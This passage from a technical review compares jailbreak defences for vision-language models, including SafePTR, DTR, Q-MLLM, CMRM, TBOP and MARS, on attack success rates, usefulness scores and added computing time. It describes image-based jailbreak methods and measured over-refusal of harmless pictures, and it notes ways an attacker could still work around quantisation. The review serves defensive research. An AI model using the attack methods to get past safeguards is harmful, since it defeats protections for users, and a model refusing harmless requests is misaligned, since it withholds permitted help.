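| MME perception | 1,503.6 → 1,538.1 | 741.6 → 796.1 | 1,540.0 → 1,541.0 |
| MM-Vet | 30.3 → 32.3 | 18.1 → 18.8 | 51.3 → 53.0 |

These reductions in ASR are very large and hold across three models with different designs. The JailBreakV-28K result matters most for comparing SafePTR with other defences, because the benchmark's harmful content is in the text, so a method that pruned only the image would have little to remove. SafePTR also prunes the text, and LLaVA's ASR with blank images fell from 31–61%, depending on the prompt style, to 5.3% or less.

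The MM-SafetyBench average covers six plainly dangerous categories and leaves out the scenarios about giving opinions and professional advice. The FigStep average includes legal, financial and health questions, on which the undefended LLaVA had an ASR of 8% or less. Without those three categories, the defence cut LLaVA's ASR from about 72% to 2.3%, so the average understates the improvement. Most of LLaVA's remaining failures on MM-SafetyBench were on requests about physical harm, where ASR was 8.2% when the image combined a picture with drawn text.

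It is less clear what the model did instead of giving a harmful answer. Dropping a tenth of the text tokens could make the model refuse, or it could garble the request so that the model answers a different question. Both outcomes count as successes for the defence under ASR. The difference may not matter much for safety, but garbling harmless users' requests would be a problem.

Surprisingly, all three models scored higher on both usefulness benchmarks with the defence than without it. LLaVA gained 34.5 points on MME, but 25 of them came from a single subtask, reading text in images. On MM-Vet, DeepSeek-VL2's score for the same skill fell from 56.7 to 49.9, although its total rose. If SafePTR made models better at reading images, we would expect both text-reading scores to rise, so it is safer to conclude only that it did no visible damage to the overall scores.

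SafePTR drops the same share of tokens from a holiday photograph as from a jailbreak. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation. They also acknowledge that the method needs access to hidden states, so outsiders cannot use it on a closed model such as GPT-4. DTR needs the same access, but the changes it makes depend on how the model responds to each image.

### The refusal direction

DTR relies on the refusal direction, an idea that Jiang and colleagues take from a 2024 study of text-only language models by Arditi and others. To find this direction, researchers average the model's hidden states over a group of harmful requests and over a group of harmless ones, then subtract one average from the other. The difference gives a direction along which the model's state changes between harmless and harmful requests.

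The team took 32 random harmful prompts from AdvBench and 32 random harmless prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions. None had an image. For each prompt, the researchers recorded f(x), the hidden state of the last token at a chosen layer, and then computed

$$d = \mu_{\text{harmless}} - \mu_{\text{harmful}}$$

where each μ is the average of f(x) over one group. Despite its name, this vector points away from refusal, from the harmful average towards the harmless one. A state further along it looks more like that of a request the model would answer.

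DTR calculates its direction once per model, and the result seems fairly stable. With directions computed from four different mixtures of datasets, DTR's ASR on one difficult attack ranged from 15.9% to 21.2%, compared with 56.9% for the undefended model. A direction based only on harmful prompts about animals worked about as well against requests about violence, privacy and money as one based on every category. It was slightly worse for self-harm, at 12.0% against 8.7%. The direction therefore appears to capture something general about harmful requests, and a developer doesn't need to collect examples of every topic.

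It is less certain whether this is the right direction for jailbreaks. Wei and colleagues think the model detects the harm but fails to refuse, so they use a different direction, which runs from the average state of harmful requests that the model refused to the average state of those it answered. When they analysed hidden states in LLaVA-1.5-7B, the largest source of variation separated harmless inputs from harmful ones, and the second largest separated refusals from jailbreaks.

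DTR's direction mixes the difference between harmful and harmless requests with the difference between refused and answered ones, because a chat model refuses nearly all plain harmful text and answers nearly all plain harmless text. If jailbroken requests already lie on the harmful side, pushing them further that way might achieve little. DTR's low attack success rates suggest that the mixed direction is good enough in practice, at least on the models tested, but they don't show which explanation is correct.

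### How DTR weights an image

In principle, one could measure an image's effect on safety by replacing the image with a perfect written description and checking how far the hidden state moves along the direction d. Some earlier defences do this with captions. Jiang and colleagues avoid captions because they take time to generate and can omit the details that make an attack work. They instead ask how far the state could move back towards the harmful side if the model paid less attention to parts of the image.

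Let α be a list of weights between 0 and 1, one for each visual token, and let x(α) be the request with its visual tokens multiplied by those weights. The team defines the reversal safety-relevant shift as

$$\max_{\alpha \in [0,1]^n} \frac{\big(f(x) - f(x(\alpha))\big)\cdot d}{\|d\|}$$

where n is the number of visual tokens. The hypothesis is that this value will be large for jailbreaks, which are harmful requests that something in the image has made look harmless. For a request that was harmless all along, no choice of weights should move the state very far.

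The researchers checked this on 100 jailbreaks from HADES, a set of attacks that uses generated pictures, drawn text and altered pixels, and 100 questions from MM-Vet. The jailbreaks had much larger shifts, and the gap widened with further optimisation. This was an easy comparison because MM-Vet's questions are ordinary. Harmless questions about frightening pictures would be a harder test, but the only evidence for those is individual examples. In one example, DTR made the model refuse to explain how to make the object in a photograph of a hand grenade, but the model still described the grenade when asked what was in the picture.

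To choose the weights, DTR minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\alpha) = \frac{f(x(\alpha))\cdot d}{\|d\|} + \lambda\,\|f(x) - f(x(\alpha))\|_2$$

The first term is the position of the reweighted request along d. Lowering it moves the request towards the harmful side, where the model tends to refuse. The second term is the distance between the new hidden state and the original one, and it discourages changes that would distort the image's meaning. The weight on that distance, λ, has a stated default of 0.1.

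As an invented example, suppose a jailbreak starts at position 4 along d, and a reweighting brings it to 1 while moving the hidden state a total distance of 5. With λ at 0.1, the loss falls from 4 to 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.5, so DTR would make the change. If moving the state the same distance for a harmless request only brings the position from 4 to 3.8, the loss would rise to 3.8 + 0.5 = 4.3, so leaving the image alone would give a lower loss. In general, a reweighting at this λ lowers the loss if the movement towards the harmful side is more than a tenth of the total movement.

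DTR carries this out in a few steps for each request:

1. It sets all the weights to 1, which leaves the image unchanged.
2. It calculates the gradient of the loss, which gives the effect of a small change in each weight.
3. It adjusts the weights to reduce the loss and clips any that fall outside the range from 0 to 1.
4. It repeats the calculation and adjustment until it has taken four steps in all.
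5. It deletes tokens whose weights are below a threshold and generates the answer from the rest.

The team recommends deleting about 20% of the visual tokens, or 115 of LLaVA-1.5's 576. This is mainly for speed, since the attack success rate (ASR) barely changed as the share of deleted tokens rose from 0% to 50%.

DTR's published settings imply much gentler weighting than this description might suggest. Its optimiser, AdamW, normally changes each weight by about the learning rate at every step. At the published rate of 0.01, four steps would lower a weight from 1 to no less than about 0.96. Yet the team reports that scaling every token equally triggers refusals only at weights of 0.5 or below. The two results may be compatible, because small changes chosen by gradient can have large effects, as attacks that alter pixels show. If so, DTR works by slightly changing the weights of a great many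 tokens, not by switching off a few bad ones.

SafePTR and DTR also differ in which tokens they treat as harmful. In its example of a violent scene, SafePTR marks tokens showing the armed figures as harmful. In DTR's grenade example, the tokens that show the meaningful parts of the image keep high weights, and Jiang and colleagues interpret the low-weight tokens as adversarial noise. Keeping the grenade makes some sense, because a model that can't see it has only a harmless-sounding question about making an object and no reason to refuse. Since both defences reduce ASR, a lower ASR is not enough to show that either has correctly identified the cause of jailbreaks.

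### DTR's results

The main tests used the Vicuna-based LLaVA-1.5-7B and a version of LLaVA built on Llama 2, a chat model with stronger safety training. GPT-4o judged whether the answers were harmful. The MM-SafetyBench figures cover its first seven categories, which the team considers the most harmful, and the JailBreakV-28K figures come from a subset of about 300 prompts. Each cell gives the ASR without the defence, then with it.

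| Attack | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-Llama2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| HADES, generated picture | 41.7% → 4.7% | 31.4% → 8.9% |
| HADES, picture with altered pixels | 75.3% → 2.4% | 44.9% → 4.8% |
| HADES, picture, drawn text and altered pixels | 80.8% → 9.1% | 56.9% → 15.9% |
| MM-SafetyBench, generated picture | 71.3% → 6.4% | 70.0% → 3.6% |
| MM-SafetyBench, drawn text | 75.5% → 5.5% | 72.7% → 3.6% |
| MM-SafetyBench, both | 78.2% → 9.1% | 74.5% → 10.0% |
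| JailBreakV-28K, stylised picture | 61.7% → 6.4% | 34.0% → 6.4% |
| JailBreakV-28K, noise | 56.5% → 15.2% | 10.6% → 2.2% |
| JailBreakV-28K, photograph | 55.3% → 6.4% | 21.3% → 4.3% |
| JailBreakV-28K, blank image | 47.3% → 7.3% | 27.7% → 3.6% |

DTR lowered ASR in every row, usually to below 10%. ASR often fell further in the Vicuna model. The researchers attribute this to weak safety training, which makes the image's effect easier both to produce and to undo. Part of the difference arises because a model that starts at 81% has further to fall than one that starts at 57%. In the JailBreakV-28K rows, a single answer changes ASR by about two percentage points, so small differences there mean little.

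DTR succeeds against text jailbreaks even though it never alters the text. This may be because the mere presence of an image weakens refusal, so reducing the image's influence brings the model closer to its text-only state. If so, DTR should not be able to stop a jailbreak that already works without an image.

When VLGuard's harmful requests came with safe images, DTR cut the share of answers containing no refusal phrase from 66.5% to 7.4%, according to the paper's detailed results. The paper wrongly describes these figures as harmfulness judged by a language model. That judge rated only 4.7% of the answers harmful before DTR and 3.1% after it. DTR did make the model refuse far more often, but the judge had not rated most of the replaced answers as harmful.

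For usefulness, the team reports scores on MM-Vet's six skills for the Llama 2 model:

| Skill | Without DTR | With DTR | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 50.3 | 50.3 | 100% |
| Reading text (OCR) | 33.4 | 30.6 | 92% |
| Knowledge | 43.5 | 40.7 | 94% |
| Language generation | 45.0 | 44.4 | 99% |
| Spatial awareness | 36.8 | 39.1 | 106% |
| Math | 29.2 | 23.8 | 82% |

Jiang and colleagues describe the losses in reading, math and knowledge as "negligible", but that understates the loss in math, where the score fell by 5.4 points, or nearly a fifth. Averaged over the six skills, the model retained about 95% of its score, so the overall loss was modest. Some of the variation may be noise, since only some of MM-Vet's 218 questions involve math. Still, one might expect math and reading to suffer, because changing one digit in a picture changes the answer to a sum, whereas a model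 can recognise a dog from many different patches.

It is also not certain which settings produced these scores. The supplement to the CVPR version lists the same six numbers for λ = 1. For the stated default of 0.1, it lists a math score of 27.7, which is a much smaller drop, but it gives identical scores for λ = 5, so one of those two rows is probably a mistake. A λ of 1 would be a strange choice because a hidden state can't move further along one direction than it moves in total, so no reweighting could reduce the loss below its starting point. Any benefit would have to come from the optimiser's first steps, before the distance term has much effect, or from the deleted tokens.

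When the team ran MME on LLaVA-1.5-7B, the perception score fell from 1,473.9 to 1,448.6, a loss of less than 2%. Nearly all of the loss came from counting objects and identifying posters and celebrities. The reasoning score rose slightly, from 277.9 to 285.4.

Both teams based their claims about usefulness on MME and MM-Vet. A model could score well on such benchmarks while refusing harmless requests more often, as with LLaVA trained on VLGuard alone. The toy water gun that Chen and colleagues used to criticise safety prompts would also be a fair test of their own method.

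## The case that safety and usefulness need not conflict

Supporters of safety fine-tuning and of token-level defences mostly argue that their methods reduce usefulness only slightly. A third group of researchers thinks a defence could make a model more useful as well as safer. They trace weak refusals to the way developers build vision-language models, which is to train a vision encoder and a language model separately and then join them. Adding an image to the input makes the hidden states differ from those on which the language model learned to refuse. If this mismatch also makes the model worse at answering questions about pictures, correcting it should help with both problems.

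Q-MLLM makes the correction by changing the visual tokens before they reach the language model, while the other proposals adjust hidden states as the model runs.

### Choosing visual tokens from a fixed list

A text token has to be one of the entries in the model's vocabulary, but a visual token can take any value. As Zhao, Li and colleagues explain in *Q-MLLM*, a paper for the NDSS security conference of February 2026, this lets an attacker adjust an image's pixels little by little until the model complies. Their remedy is vector quantisation, which replaces each visual vector with the nearest entry in a learned list called a codebook. For the vector H_j of patch j, the replacement is

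$$\tilde{H}_j = e_{k}, \qquad k = \arg\min_i \|H_j - e_i\|_2^2$$

where e₁, e₂ and so on are the codebook's entries. Q-MLLM's patch codebook has 16,000 of them.

Suppose a codebook has only two entries, at 0 and 10 on a line. A patch at 2 becomes 0. If an attacker moves the patch to 4, it still becomes 0, so the change has no effect. The attacker has to move it past 5 to change the token, which then becomes 10.

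Quantisation also makes it harder to search for a harmful image. Attackers usually calculate a gradient, which measures how a small change to each pixel would affect the answer. After quantisation, a small change usually has no effect, so there is no useful gradient. In the researchers' tests, the attack on LLaVA-1.5 kept improving over hundreds of steps, while the attack on Q-MLLM stalled after about 250. This protection is not guaranteed, because an attacker with the model's weights could try the same kind of approximate gradient that the researchers used to train the codebooks. The researchers also give no guarantee against random search.

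A second codebook, with 128 entries, handles the image as a whole. CLIP summarises the image in one vector, which LLaVA normally discards. Q-MLLM matches this vector to a codebook entry and, if that entry is blacklisted, refuses before anything reaches the language model. To make the blacklist, the researchers ran 50 images from each harmful category and 500 neutral images through the model. They blacklisted an entry if more than 60% of the images matched to it came from a single harmful category.

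Training has two stages. In the first, the encoder and language model stay frozen while the projection and codebooks learn from 558,000 captioned images. The loss is

$$L_{\text{text}} + 0.5\,(L_{\text{patch}} + L_{\text{image}}) + 0.1\,L_{\text{caption}}$$

The first term rewards correct captions. The next two pull the encoder's vectors and the codebook entries towards each other, and the last pulls the whole-image entry towards the language model's representation of the caption. In the second stage, the visual parts stay frozen and the language model trains on LLaVA's 665,000 instruction examples.

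Q-MLLM's two training stages took 30.1 hours on one H100 GPU, compared with 29.3 for LLaVA-1.5, and needed no examples of refusals. Like VLGuard's mixed fine-tuning, this adds little work for the developer of a new model but a lot for the owner of a finished one. Q-MLLM belongs partly to both families of defences because it changes tokens and also needs training.

The researchers built versions based on LLaVA-1.5 and on InstructBLIP, an older model with a different design. The table shows their safety scores converted to attack success rates (ASRs). Each cell gives the result for the ordinary model, then for the quantised version.

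| Test | LLaVA-1.5-7B | InstructBLIP-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Altered pixels (ImgJP, no limit on the change), ASR | 73.8% → 0% | 66.8% → 0% |
| FigStep, ASR | 57.0% → 3.4% | 56.8% → 9.8% |
| MM-SafetyBench, ASR | 35.2% → 3.5% | 33.6% → 12.2% |
| ScienceQA (multiple-choice science questions) | 61.2 → 66.2 | 55.4 → 55.5 |
| POPE (claims to see absent objects) | 83.3 → 78.9 | 72.2 → 71.8 |

The LLaVA comparison is hard to interpret because, according to the paper, Q-MLLM uses Llama 2 as its language model and LLaVA-1.5 uses Vicuna. This difference could explain some of the safety gain and the rise on ScienceQA. With InstructBLIP, usefulness barely changed, which supports the claim that a model can be made safer with little loss of usefulness, but not that the defence makes it more useful. A version of Q-MLLM with extra training on LLaVA-NeXT's data beat LLaVA-1.5 on ScienceQA, POPE and MM-Vet, but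 LLaVA-1.5 did not have that extra training. Quantisation itself added only about 5% to the time per answer.

Zhao and colleagues also found that the LLaVA-based version wrongly rejected 3.6% of neutral images and the InstructBLIP version 6.6%. These apparently low rates depend on what counts as harmful. The harmful categories include alcohol, cigarettes and knives, and the researchers asked the model only to describe each picture. It declined to describe 76% of the alcohol pictures. Zhao and colleagues count such refusals as successes, whereas another tester might call them over-refusals. Because the blacklist does not take the user's question into account, someone who wants help reading a wine label could get the same refusal as someone with a harmful request.

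### Subtracting the effect of an image

Liu and colleagues, who found that even a blank image made LLaVA-1.5 far less safe, tried to correct the hidden states directly. They assume that an image contributes useful information plus an unwanted shift, and that a blank image contributes only the shift. For a request x and an image v, their estimate of the ideal hidden state is

$$h^*(x, v) = h(x, v) + \alpha\,\big[h(x) - h(x, \text{blank})\big]$$

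where α sets the strength of the correction. (A later equation in the paper has the opposite sign, which would push the state further from text.) Their method, CMRM, makes this change to the last input token at every layer. One version calculates the shift afresh for each request. The other uses a single direction per layer, calculated in advance from a set of examples.

When harmful requests came with harmless photographs, LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate of unsafe answers fell from 61.5% to 3.2% with the first version of CMRM and 5.4% with the second. The rate for text alone was 1.9%, so CMRM recovered nearly all the lost safety. But when both versions were tested on three models with two usefulness benchmarks, ten of the twelve scores fell and two rose, with changes between −2.2 and +0.8 points.

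Some of the safe answers were also not proper refusals. When a user asked how to hurt people with skis, LLaVA with α set to 2 replied, "I am not sure about something". At the recommended strength of 1, the per-request version apologised and said it didn't know what the user meant. These replies are harmless, but they suggest that the correction can confuse the model as well as restore its refusals. The researchers did not test whether harmless requests received similar replies.

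### Projecting the image's effect away

Han, Seol and colleagues (2026), in *Two Birds, One Projection*, make the strongest claim that safety and usefulness can rise together. They argue that CMRM falls short because the size of the unwanted shift varies between requests, so no single α suits them all. Their method, TBOP, also uses an unwanted direction but removes everything along it, however large the shift.

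To find the directions, the team recorded how a blank image changed the last token's hidden state for many requests. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, then picked out the 32 directions that accounted for most of these changes, about 89% of the variation. With these directions as the columns of a matrix V, the corrected state is

$$\tilde{h} = (I - V V^\top)\,h$$

where I is the identity matrix and VVᵀh is the part of h that lies along the 32 directions. In two dimensions, if the unwanted direction were the horizontal axis, a state of (3, 4) would become (0, 4), and so would a state of (9, 4).

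The main direction from MM-SafetyBench, which measures safety, and the main one from MME, which measures usefulness, had a cosine similarity of at least 0.6, so they were related but far from identical. Pushing hidden states further along either direction made the model less safe and less accurate, and did more damage than random noise of the same size. In extreme cases, the model answered "No" to every yes-or-no question.

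The main results are for LLaVA-1.6, another name for LLaVA-NeXT, with Llama Guard 4 as the safety judge:

| Test | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench, ASR | 38.9% → 5.1% | 32.9% → 2.6% |
| HADES, ASR | 39.1% → 5.5% | 28.9% → 1.7% |
| MM-Vet | 41.9 → 44.0 | 45.6 → 50.0 |
| ScienceQA | 57.2 → 63.1 | 59.8 → 65.2 |
| MME | 1,715 → 1,870 | 1,773 → 1,799 |

Every score improved. The paper also reports gains in both safety and usefulness for InstructBLIP, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2.5. MM-Vet has only 218 questions, so chance could explain a rise of two points. ScienceQA has 4,241, so gains of more than five points on both models are too large to be sampling noise. The directions came from parts of MM-SafetyBench and MME that were not used for scoring, so the gains on HADES and ScienceQA show that the method works on other datasets.

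It is less clear whether the model understands images better. The researchers say TBOP edits one hidden state per request, in the final layer, just before the model chooses its first word. On MME and ScienceQA, the first word can be the whole answer. The undefended model wrongly answered "No" to about 15% of the questions where the answer was "Yes", so TBOP may raise scores by correcting a tendency to answer "No". That would be a real improvement on such tests, but much narrower than an improvement in visual reasoning.

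An experiment that varied the source of the directions also weakens the claim of a shared cause. Directions from MM-SafetyBench alone reduced ASR to 7.1% and raised the MME score by 90 points, which suggests some overlap. Directions from MME alone raised the MME score by 53 points but reduced ASR only to 36.5%. If the same distortion caused both problems, the MME directions should have restored far more refusals.

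TBOP's safety figures are also hard to interpret because Han and colleagues stop the model as soon as it writes a phrase such as "I'm sorry", which would cut off any answer that apologises and then complies. They do not report how much this rule contributes to the results. TBOP did little against images with optimised pixels, the kind of attack that Q-MLLM handles best. On the 7B model, a toxicity detector's score fell only from 82.3 to 78.1. Han and colleagues also did not measure how often the model refuses harmless requests that look or sound risky.

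### Correcting the image's effect before adding refusal

*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) measures refusals of safe images on five recent models. Its method, MARS, uses a refusal direction from text, much as DTR does, but shifts hidden states along that direction, whereas DTR reweights tokens.

In early tests, the steered models refused unsafe pictures more often than safe ones at most layers, but steering at some layers caused heavy over-refusal. At one layer of Gemma 3, it led the model to refuse 96.4% of safe pictures. In that model, the hidden states for images already pointed towards refusal, whatever the pictures showed. MARS therefore subtracts the average state for 128 plain images in random colours, μ, before it checks the direction. If d is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, the new state is

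$$h' = \begin{cases} h + r\,d & \text{if } (h-\mu)\cdot d > 0\\ h & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The step size r is the distance from h − μ to the average state for refused text or for accepted text, whichever is nearer. MARS makes the change at a single layer, which it selects using text examples and the plain images.

The researchers asked each model to caption safe and unsafe pictures, and used MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, to test usefulness:

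| Model | Unsafe images refused | Safe images refused | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2% → 43.3% | 0.1% → 1.3% | 39.8 → 39.8 |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2% → 68.1% | 0.1% → 7.3% | 50.1 → 50.1 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 11.2% → 70.4% | 0.5% → 10.3% | 51.3 → 51.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2% → 78.5% | 0.1% → 2.2% | 50.8 → 50.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9% → 51.1% | 0.1% → 0.6% | 50.8 → 38.2 |

Without the subtraction, Molmo2 refused 99.2% of safe images. Correcting for the way images affect hidden states removed most of this over-refusal, which is the best evidence that the effect causes part of the trade-off. But some over-refusal remained, and no model became noticeably more useful. Qwen3.5's MMMU score fell by a quarter. D'Incà and colleagues attribute this to "modest over-refusal", which is hard to reconcile with a refusal rate of 0.6% on safe images. Either the exam questions trigger refusals that ordinary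 pictures don't, or the steering damages the model's reasoning.

*Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) addresses over-refusal with NullSteer, a method that finds the directions harmless requests use and steers only outside them.

### Whether both can improve together

To support the view fully, a study would have to show a gain in usefulness larger than noise, find it in more than one model, and check that over-refusal did not rise. None of these studies does all three. TBOP meets the first two conditions but did not test over-refusal. MARS did test it, but over-refusal rose on all five models and usefulness did not improve. Q-MLLM's clearest gain came with a change of language model, and CMRM's two gains were under one point. Yin and colleagues estimated that chance alone can move a score by about 1.4 points on a 190-question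 test and about 2 points on a 98-question test.

The missing over-refusal test matters because adding an image can change how often a model refuses harmless requests as well as harmful ones. When Zhang and colleagues attached a blank canvas to requests, refusal rates clearly changed in 14 of their 22 model settings, both for harmful requests and for harmless ones that sound risky. The two rates always moved in the same direction. The models' ability to tell the two kinds of request apart, measured by d′, showed no clear change in 11 settings, fell in eight and rose in three. In many models, then, an image mainly changes how strict the model is, and undoing the image's effect would just reverse that change.

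In the LLaVA-1.5 model retrained on cleaned data, the canvas roughly halved refusals of harmful requests, but it also cut refusals of harmless ones from 20.9% to 4.8%, and d′ stayed at about 1.1. Perfectly correcting for the canvas would double refusals of harmful requests but quadruple refusals of harmless ones, and benchmarks such as MME and ScienceQA would probably not detect the increase in harmless refusals. In Qwen3-VL-2B, where the canvas makes the model stricter, the same correction would nearly halve refusals of harmless requests but also lower refusals of harmful ones from 96.8% to 90.1%.

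This view fits better where the image also reduces d′. For MiMo-VL-7B-RL with reasoning switched off, d′ is about 1.7 for text and 1.3 with the canvas, so a correction could help the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones. But returning the model to its text-only behaviour would also raise refusals of harmless requests from 20.2% to 43.6%. To avoid that, a defence would have to restore the text-only d′ without restoring the stricter threshold for refusal.

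## What each defence costs in training and running time

Even a defence that made a model both safer and more useful would take extra work or computing time. A developer may have to build a set of examples, train on it, test the result, and accept slower answers. With safety fine-tuning, nearly all of the extra work and computing happens before release, while token-level defences need no training but add time to every query.

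Papers on runtime defences routinely call fine-tuning expensive. *SafeSteer* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as "costly". The DTR paper (Jiang and colleagues) says it "tends to be computationally expensive" and cites the VLGuard study among its examples, although VLGuard's training took under an hour on two GPUs. The SafePTR paper (Chen and colleagues) gives figures, but not for the data or hardware that safety fine-tuning needs: 1,223,000 training samples and 64 V100 GPUs for a method called TGA, and 71,000 samples for one called Immune.

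### What the TGA and Immune figures measure

*Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* (Xu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) presents text-guided alignment (TGA), a method for use while building a vision-language model. Its 1,223,000 training samples are the 558,000 that LLaVA's developers used to train the projection network plus their 665,000 instruction examples. Building LLaVA-1.5 without any safety method requires the same data.

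The SafePTR paper says that these samples train "a safety preference model", but TGA has no such model. Xu and colleagues present TGA as a way to make images trigger the language model's existing refusals "without any safety fine-tuning on the visual modality". They leave VLGuard out of their comparisons because they consider it unfair to compare TGA with methods that train on harmful images.

For each training image, LLaVA-1.5-13B writes a caption, and a search model finds a related text in a collection of about 1.16 million. Training then pulls the image's hidden states towards those of the caption. If I, C and R are the average hidden states of the image, the caption and the retrieved text at one layer, TGA adds this loss at that layer:

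$$-\cos(I, C) + \log\!\big(1 + e^{\cos(R, C) - \cos(I, C)}\big)$$

The first term falls as the image comes to resemble its caption. The second rises if the retrieved text is closer to the caption than the image is. This is meant to give a picture of a weapon hidden states like those of a sentence about a weapon, which the language model has learned to treat with caution.

TGA's extra work is therefore the captioning, the searching and an additional pass through the model for each caption. This could be substantial for 1.2 million examples, but the paper reports neither how long it took nor the total training time, so the amount of computing can't be calculated from its figure of 64 GPUs. Zhao and colleagues needed only 29.3 hours on one H100 to train LLaVA-1.5 for their comparison with Q-MLLM.

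TGA also improved safety much less than VLGuard did, though on a different test. When asked to describe harmful pictures, it gave safe answers for 9% to 31% of them, depending on the category. LLaVA-1.6 with the same language model gave safe answers for less than 2% in every category.

The figure for Immune is misleading in a different way, because Immune doesn't fine-tune the vision-language model. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Immune*, use a second model, a safety reward model, to steer the choice of words while the first one writes. *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) gives the score for a candidate next word y as

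$$\text{score}(y) = \log p(y) + \lambda\, r(y)$$

where p(y) is the probability that the original model gives the word, r(y) is the reward model's rating of the answer with that word added, and λ sets how much the rating counts. More harmful continuations get lower ratings. As an invented example, suppose "Sure" has a log-probability of −0.2 and a reward of −3, while "Sorry" has −2 and +1. With λ at 1, the scores are −3.2 and −1, so the answer begins with "Sorry".

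The 71,000 samples most likely trained the reward model. A developer could reuse that model or substitute another. *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* used GPT-4o to score partial answers. Using GPT-4o avoids the training but adds calls to a second large model during every answer. Immune is better grouped with the runtime defences, and most of its overhead is added time per query.

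### Data and testing

A better argument about expense, from Xu and colleagues, is that harmful examples with images take much more human effort to collect than text, and that audio and video would be harder still. VLGuard is public, so developers who agree with its rules don't have to pay to build such a set again. A company that wants its model to discuss alcohol or give medical information would have to edit the examples or write its own.

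Testing a fine-tuned model can take more computing than training it. Chen and colleagues report that LLaVA-1.5 takes 3.52 seconds per answer. At that speed, running MM-SafetyBench's 5,040 image-text pairs one at a time takes 4.9 hours, while VLGuard's post-hoc training takes less than 2 GPU-hours. Zong and colleagues tested their models on about ten datasets, including text attacks, image attacks, general knowledge and science questions, and paid for GPT-4V as a judge on one of them. Running several queries at once would shorten testing considerably, but it would also shorten it for training-free methods.

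Those methods need testing too, because a defence that alters hidden states can damage a model just as new weights can. SafePTR requires no training, but it does require a search for the right layers in each new model. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, a two-layer window has 31 possible positions. Trying FigStep's 500 attacks at every position, again at 3.52 seconds each, would take about 15 hours. A developer could shorten the search by using fewer attacks or cutting the answers short, and someone who uses a model that SafePTR's developers already tested can copy their settings.

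DTR needs less preparation. A GPU can process in seconds the 64 short prompts used to compute DTR's refusal direction. The developer still has to choose the layer, the number of steps and the weight λ, and check that these settings suit the model.

### Time added to each query

Fine-tuning leaves the model's speed unchanged, while runtime defences differ widely in how much time they add.

The two main sets of timings include three other defences. AdaShield adds a written instruction telling the model to inspect the image for harmful content. CoCA calculates the odds of each possible next word with and without a written safety rule, then amplifies the difference. ShiftDC, from Zou and colleagues, converts the image to a caption and uses the caption to correct the model's hidden states. The table gives average seconds per query.

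| Defence | Chen and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 | Jiang and colleagues, harmless MM-Vet questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.52 | 3.65 |
| SafePTR | 3.67 | – |
| DTR | – | 4.01 |
| AdaShield | 3.62 | 5.24 |
| CoCA | 7.02 | 4.26 |
| Immune | 4.98 | – |
| ShiftDC | – | 10.66 |

SafePTR adds 0.15 seconds, or 4%, although its abstract claims no computational overhead. On three other models, it adds between 1% and 2.5%. An increase of this size makes sense because SafePTR runs two of the 32 layers twice while the model reads the input. This adds about 6% more work at that stage, but writing the answer takes most of the time.

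The 0.15-second figure may partly reflect a difference between machines. Chen and colleagues say they ran all their experiments on four RTX 3090 GPUs. But for both LLaVA models, their times for the undefended model, AdaShield, CoCA and Immune match, to the hundredth of a second, times that Immune's developers had published earlier from a machine with two RTX A6000s. Chen and colleagues may have copied those times and timed only SafePTR on their own GPUs.

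DTR adds 0.36 seconds, or 10%, to running time on a single H100. Each of its four steps needs a forward pass to find the hidden state and a backward pass to find the gradient. Jiang and colleagues save time by working at one middle layer, such as the 15th, so neither pass covers the whole model. If a backward pass takes about as long as a forward one, the four steps take roughly as long as reading the prompt four more times. Deleting some visual tokens then saves a little time while the model writes its answer.

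DTR's 10% increase in running time applies to questions with fairly long answers. If an application needs only "yes" or "no", the undefended model might finish in a fraction of a second while DTR's four steps would take just as long, so the percentage could be several times higher. Each step would also be slower on newer models that turn one picture into thousands of tokens, but it is hard to estimate by how much from LLaVA-1.5, which uses only 576.

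The timings for ShiftDC support the DTR paper's objection to captions, because writing one before the answer nearly triples the total time. The figures for the other defences are much harder to reconcile. AdaShield adds 0.10 seconds in one set of timings and 1.59 in the other, while CoCA adds 3.50 and 0.61. The 1.59-second figure is odd because the DTR paper reports using AdaShield-S, which has a fixed prompt, and a few dozen extra words should take very little time to read. Differences in answer length or software might explain it. Because the two sets of timings disagree so much, SafePTR's 0.15 seconds and DTR's 0.36 do not establish which is faster.

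### When fine-tuning becomes cheaper

Training is a single payment and a runtime defence is a charge on every query, so there is some number of queries at which the two are equal:

$$N = \frac{\text{GPU-seconds spent on training}}{\text{GPU-seconds added to each query}}$$

VLGuard's post-hoc training took at most 2 GPU-hours, or 7,200 GPU-seconds. DTR adds 0.36 seconds to each query, so its extra running time reaches that total after 20,000 queries. SafePTR adds 0.15 seconds and reaches it after 48,000 queries, while ShiftDC adds 7.01 seconds and reaches it after about 1,000. At one query per second, DTR would reach it in under six hours and SafePTR in about thirteen. After a million queries, DTR would have used 100 extra GPU-hours and SafePTR about 42.

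For a busy service, a small fine-tuning run clearly uses less computing than DTR. The opposite is true for someone who tries many models briefly. If a researcher wants to put 500 questions to each of ten models of LLaVA's size, fine-tuning all ten could take up to 20 GPU-hours, whereas DTR would add half an hour in total.

The calculation counts a second on any GPU equally, but the training ran on A100s and DTR ran on an H100, which is faster and more expensive. If an H100 second costs twice as much as an A100 second, DTR's break-even point falls to 10,000 queries. SafePTR's would rise, because it ran on RTX 3090s and A6000s, which are cheaper than A100s. The calculation also assumes that each query has a GPU to itself. Servers normally process many queries together, so a defence that delays the user by 0.36 seconds may use more or less than 0.36 seconds of a GPU's capacity.

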